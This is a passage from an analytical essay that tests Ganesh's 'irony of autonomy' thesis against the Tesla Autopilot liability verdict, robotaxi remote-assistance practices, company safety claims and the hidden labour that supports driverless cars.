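Ganesh went further in the podcast and said that after a crash the human is "always caught" in a moral crumple zone. A recent American case shows that "always" is too strong. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside, killing her and severely injuring him.

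McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family. They also sued Tesla, which argued that McGee alone was at fault. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to the car trade publication CBT News. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Despite the large award, the jury held McGee mostly responsible, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it.

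The jury accepted a version of the argument about Uber, finding that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make it possible for drivers to stop paying attention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The ruling that sent the case to a jury had mentioned a 2016 promotional video, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The video, which later turned out to be staged, told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Elish recounts that a year before the video, Elon Musk had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel because they were still responsible. Tesla was telling customers that the car drove itself while leaving them liable if it didn't, which is close to what Ganesh means by the irony of autonomy.

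Tesla has appealed the verdict, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief in July 2026 asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing in part that it would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to the electric-vehicle site Electrek.

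Even if the verdict stands, it contradicts Ganesh more directly than it does Elish, who wrote about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. It also concerns a customer using a product, whereas Vasquez was an employee doing a job that her employer had designed. The case was civil, and in a civil case a company can share the blame by paying damages. In criminal cases in Tempe and California, prosecutors charged the person in the driving seat. The California driver was charged with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after his Tesla went through a red light on Autopilot and killed two people.

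## How has the argument been received, and does it hold for cars with no driver?

Ganesh's article had 39 Scopus citations in July 2026, according to Leuphana University's publication record. Published criticism of it is scarce, and researchers who study the politics of driverless cars mostly share its outlook. The article belongs to a special collection that Stilgoe and Mladenović introduced in *The politics of autonomous vehicles* (2022). Most of the collection's papers began at a London workshop in December 2019. The editors were tired of debates about whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, and wanted researchers to ask who wins, who loses, who decides and who pays.

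Stilgoe and Mladenović mention Ganesh in a single sentence, in a passage about the conditions a driverless car needs, such as suitable roads and a network connection. Companies mention these conditions less readily than what their cars can do. Stilgoe and Mladenović credit her with the point that autonomy means connection and mutual influence rather than separation. This is a fair summary, but they do not examine the idea. When they discuss labour, where her argument would seem most useful, they cite other researchers for the view that automation displaces human work rather than directly replacing it.

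The closest thing to independent evidence for Ganesh's argument is Tennant and Stilgoe's (2021) interview study of about 50 developers, researchers and policymakers. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* lists Ganesh's article among its references but takes its main concept from the French thinker Bruno Latour. "Attachments" are the relationships with people, objects and institutions that a technology depends on, even when its makers promise freedom from them. According to an industry joke, you know a car is driverless because it has two people in the front. When asked, developers acknowledged many attachments, and one described a team of 100 people in India who labelled laser scans for maps.

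Some developers hoped that enough data would let a car cope with anything, though one sceptic pointed out that nobody has data on a hawk and a violin falling off a truck together. Others planned to master one area at a time, and some wanted streets and pedestrians to become more predictable. Most saw the cost of the hidden labour as a short-term investment and expected it to fall sharply once the cars were ready for wide use. Ganesh sees the dependence on people as part of machine autonomy itself, so she and the developers expect different things as the cars improve.

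Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay based on a year inside a robotics laboratory, calls machine autonomy a performance that hidden workers sustain. At one conference, a humanoid robot hugged its presenter while an operator hidden from the audience controlled every movement. The essay does not cite Ganesh, which suggests that her idea is common among critics of automation, not that her article has shaped the field. Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026) still draw on Bainbridge's older irony in *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, a study of nine people who plan automation at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The planners concentrated on full automation and left questions about workers until later.

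### Irony as a form of critique

Ganesh's 2025 book *Auto-Correct* develops the idea further, and she discussed it with Muravyov, who teaches ethics to engineers. He said that critics of technology usually try to expose what happens behind the scenes, and computer science students can feel this takes the joy out of their work. Irony lets them smile first and then wonder whether everything needs automating. Ganesh said that people sometimes tell her she is not hard enough on the industry, but she wants room for both the problems and the possibilities. She called irony "a politics of not turning away" in which people also refuse to be fully reconciled with digital technology.

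Her best example comes from asking a disabled colleague whether they wanted technology that worked better. The colleague said no, because when a device runs too smoothly people assume it always will, and because breakdowns show who is being left out. Bainbridge also wanted systems to fail obviously, but so that an operator could step in before it was too late.

This kind of irony works well in a classroom, but it is hard to test, because someone who expects to live with a contradiction has no reason to give it up when the cars improve. Ganesh also complained to Muravyov that people excuse today's failures by saying the real version is coming later. That complaint is weaker now that cars run with nobody at the wheel in some cities. But she has also made claims that can be checked, such as when she told The Good Robot in December 2021 that driverless cars still needed human operators.

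### Cars with nobody at the wheel

If "operator" means someone in the driving seat, her claim already had an exception when she made it. According to Tennant and Stilgoe, in early 2021 Waymo was running cars without drivers, supported by a large staff, on most roads in a 50-square-mile area of Chandler, Arizona. Herger (2026) reported in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* that by October 2026 the company had about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles and operated in 15 American metropolitan areas.

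Tesla started later and is much smaller. On 3 September it announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles with no safety monitor inside, up from 380,000 in late July (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). According to *自动驾驶爱好者，下一批Robotaxi初期会不会配安全员啊？* (马力工坊 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese finance site, Tesla runs robotaxis this way in seven cities in Texas and Florida but still uses safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area because of local regulation.

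Other services also keep people on board. Motional's cars typically run with a human supervisor inside, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven American companies. Munich's first robotaxis will not drive themselves, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

### The people on the other end of the line

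All seven companies in Markey's report employ remote assistants. When a car meets something its software cannot interpret, such as a road closure, the software sends a request, an assistant looks at the scene and answers, and the software decides what to do with the answer. Waymo stresses in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants do not watch the cars continuously and that the software can reject their advice. Signals typically take about 150 milliseconds one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. A separate team in the United States deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

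Waymo told Congress that it has never used remote driving on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of its American staff can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training. Tesla's staff, by contrast, can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, Markey's report found. By SAE's standard, a Tesla under remote control is not driving itself, even if it drove itself for the rest of the trip. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counts five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports. These show that Tesla's operators have used this control, but not how often.

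Remote assistance avoids part of Bainbridge's monitoring problem, because an assistant who answers requests does not have to stay alert for hours while a car drives itself without trouble. But the assistant joins partway through a situation without having seen what led to it, whereas the plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to learn the state of the process before taking over.

Remote assistance also reverses her "impossible task" of checking a more capable computer, because the software has to check a person's advice about a situation it could not resolve alone. It may well be able to reject advice that would cause a collision, but it is less likely to detect a wrong answer to its query. According to Markey's report, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The senator's staff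 suggest that a slow connection or unfamiliarity with American traffic law may have played a part, but they offer no evidence for either.

### How much help does a car get?

None of the seven companies would say how often its remote assistants step in. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and Tesla left the question out of its reply, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*. Waymo's staffing figures still give a rough upper limit on its rate.

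In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each. That is about one employee for every ten cars. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so assistants' working time averaged less than two minutes per ride.

The cars also drove more than four million miles a week, which is 200,000 to 267,000 hours of driving if they averaged 15 to 20 mph. The assistants' working hours equal 4 to 6 percent of that total, and the assistants probably spend some of those hours waiting for requests. Unless assistants often help several cars at once, a Waymo car drives without human advice at least 94 percent of the time.

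Markey's report says that if assistants help frequently, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention". Waymo's cars do not rely heavily on people when reliance is measured by time, but time is a poor measure of importance, since one answer beside a school bus can matter more than an hour on an empty road. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the fleet grows, its cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. The number of requests for help per mile, and what happens when nobody answers, would show much more about how far the cars depend on people.

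### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo says its cars have 16 times fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Carscoops reported in August 2026. The company made this comparison itself, and the result depends on which drivers, roads and crashes it counts. Still, those choices would have to skew the figure more than sixteenfold for Waymo's cars to have a worse record than human drivers.

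Waymo's safety record reflects the whole operation, including the assistants, the mapped streets and the maintenance staff. It is good evidence that a car can be safe without a person in the driving seat, but it cannot show how safe the car would be without the people elsewhere, because Waymo does not run the car without them.

Tesla's best-known safety figures mostly concern a different arrangement, in which a customer sits at the wheel and supervises the software. The company says cars using this system have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned how Tesla counts crashes. Tesla includes a crash if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A crash ten seconds after the software disengaged would fall under the federal rule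 but not appear in Tesla's figures. Someone who took over at short notice and failed to prevent the crash would then look like an ordinary bad driver, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone.

Motorhead uses the federal reports to argue that crashes have been rising faster than mileage for both customers' cars and Tesla's robotaxis. Part of the rise in customers' crashes may come from more difficult driving, since the share of miles driven away from highways grew from 36 to 42 percent in under a year. Neither Tesla nor Motorhead provides a reliable comparison between the driverless taxis and human drivers.

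### Has the work gone, shrunk or moved?

Ganesh's argument can support three claims about labour, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is that automation never eliminates human work. This has held so far, since every company Markey questioned still employs people to help its cars. In a Financial Times article summarised by MIT News, Ashley Nunes, a researcher who examined the cost of Waymo's support staff, wrote that "driverless will not mean humanless" unless something changes. But the claim is weak, because one person looking after a thousand cars would make it true.

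The stronger claim that automation does not reduce the amount of human work is false for driving itself. Driving Waymo's weekly mileage would take people the equivalent of 5,000 to 6,700 full-time jobs, compared with 294 for remote assistance. For the total to stay the same, the company would need at least 4,700 other workers for its 3,000 cars. Burleigh (2026), in *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*, reports an industry estimate of 190 workers to build and service every 1,000 vehicles deployed in a year. Even if Waymo had deployed all 3,000 cars in one year, that would add only 570 workers.

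These figures leave out engineers, mappers, customer support and the people who label images. While fleets are small, such workers could make up much of the difference. But software trained to recognise cyclists can run in 30,000 cars as easily as in 3,000, whereas every extra taxi needs more drivers. The developers who expected the labour cost of each car to fall were therefore probably right about the direction, though cars will still need cleaning, repairs and occasional advice. Waymo's fleet has grown by at least a third since February, but without a newer count of assistants we cannot tell whether each one now covers more cars. The calculation also doesn't show how many drivers have lost work, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home.

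The claim closest to Ganesh's own is that the work moves to places where it is less visible and worse paid. There is good evidence that it becomes less visible. A passenger can see a taxi driver but not a remote assistant. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo published an outline of their work in 2024, but Markey's report describes the public as largely unaware of such workers before his investigation.

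Taxi drivers also do more than drive, and without them other people have to do the rest of their job. With no driver to discourage bad behaviour, some Waymo passengers leave disgusting messes for the company's fleet handlers, according to King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. A depot worker interviewed by Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, had found worse than human faeces on a back seat. Some of the work falls to public emergency services instead of the company. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door, whereas a taxi driver would have turned round and woken him.

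Whether the work is worse paid depends on the job. The surveys of data labellers in India and Kenya found very low wages, but the evidence on remote assistance is mixed. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, employs its assistants directly in Texas and Pennsylvania and offers them bonuses, shares and benefits, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. They work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week, and must leave their desks during breaks. Some used to be the company's vehicle operators. Aurora was writing to a senator who was investigating it, so it had reason to present the job well, but its claims are specific enough to check.

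Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a local driving licence rather than an American one, and they go through criminal background checks and drug tests. Waymo does not mention pay in its public account of the job. Lower wages are an obvious reason to put the work there, though Waymo says its global teams let it provide service around the clock. A fair test would also need to include what the drivers earned before, since taxi and ride-hailing work is often poorly paid too.

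How drivers fare depends largely on which new jobs they can get. Waymo pays for scholarships to train technicians in the United States. Burleigh reports that Anthony Tan, head of the Singapore-based ride-hailing company Grab, has suggested that drivers could become remote safety drivers, change sensors or label data. A driver who learned to repair sensors might end up better off, but one who moved to labelling images at the rates paid in India or Kenya would be doing the kind of work that Ganesh says the word "autonomous" hides.
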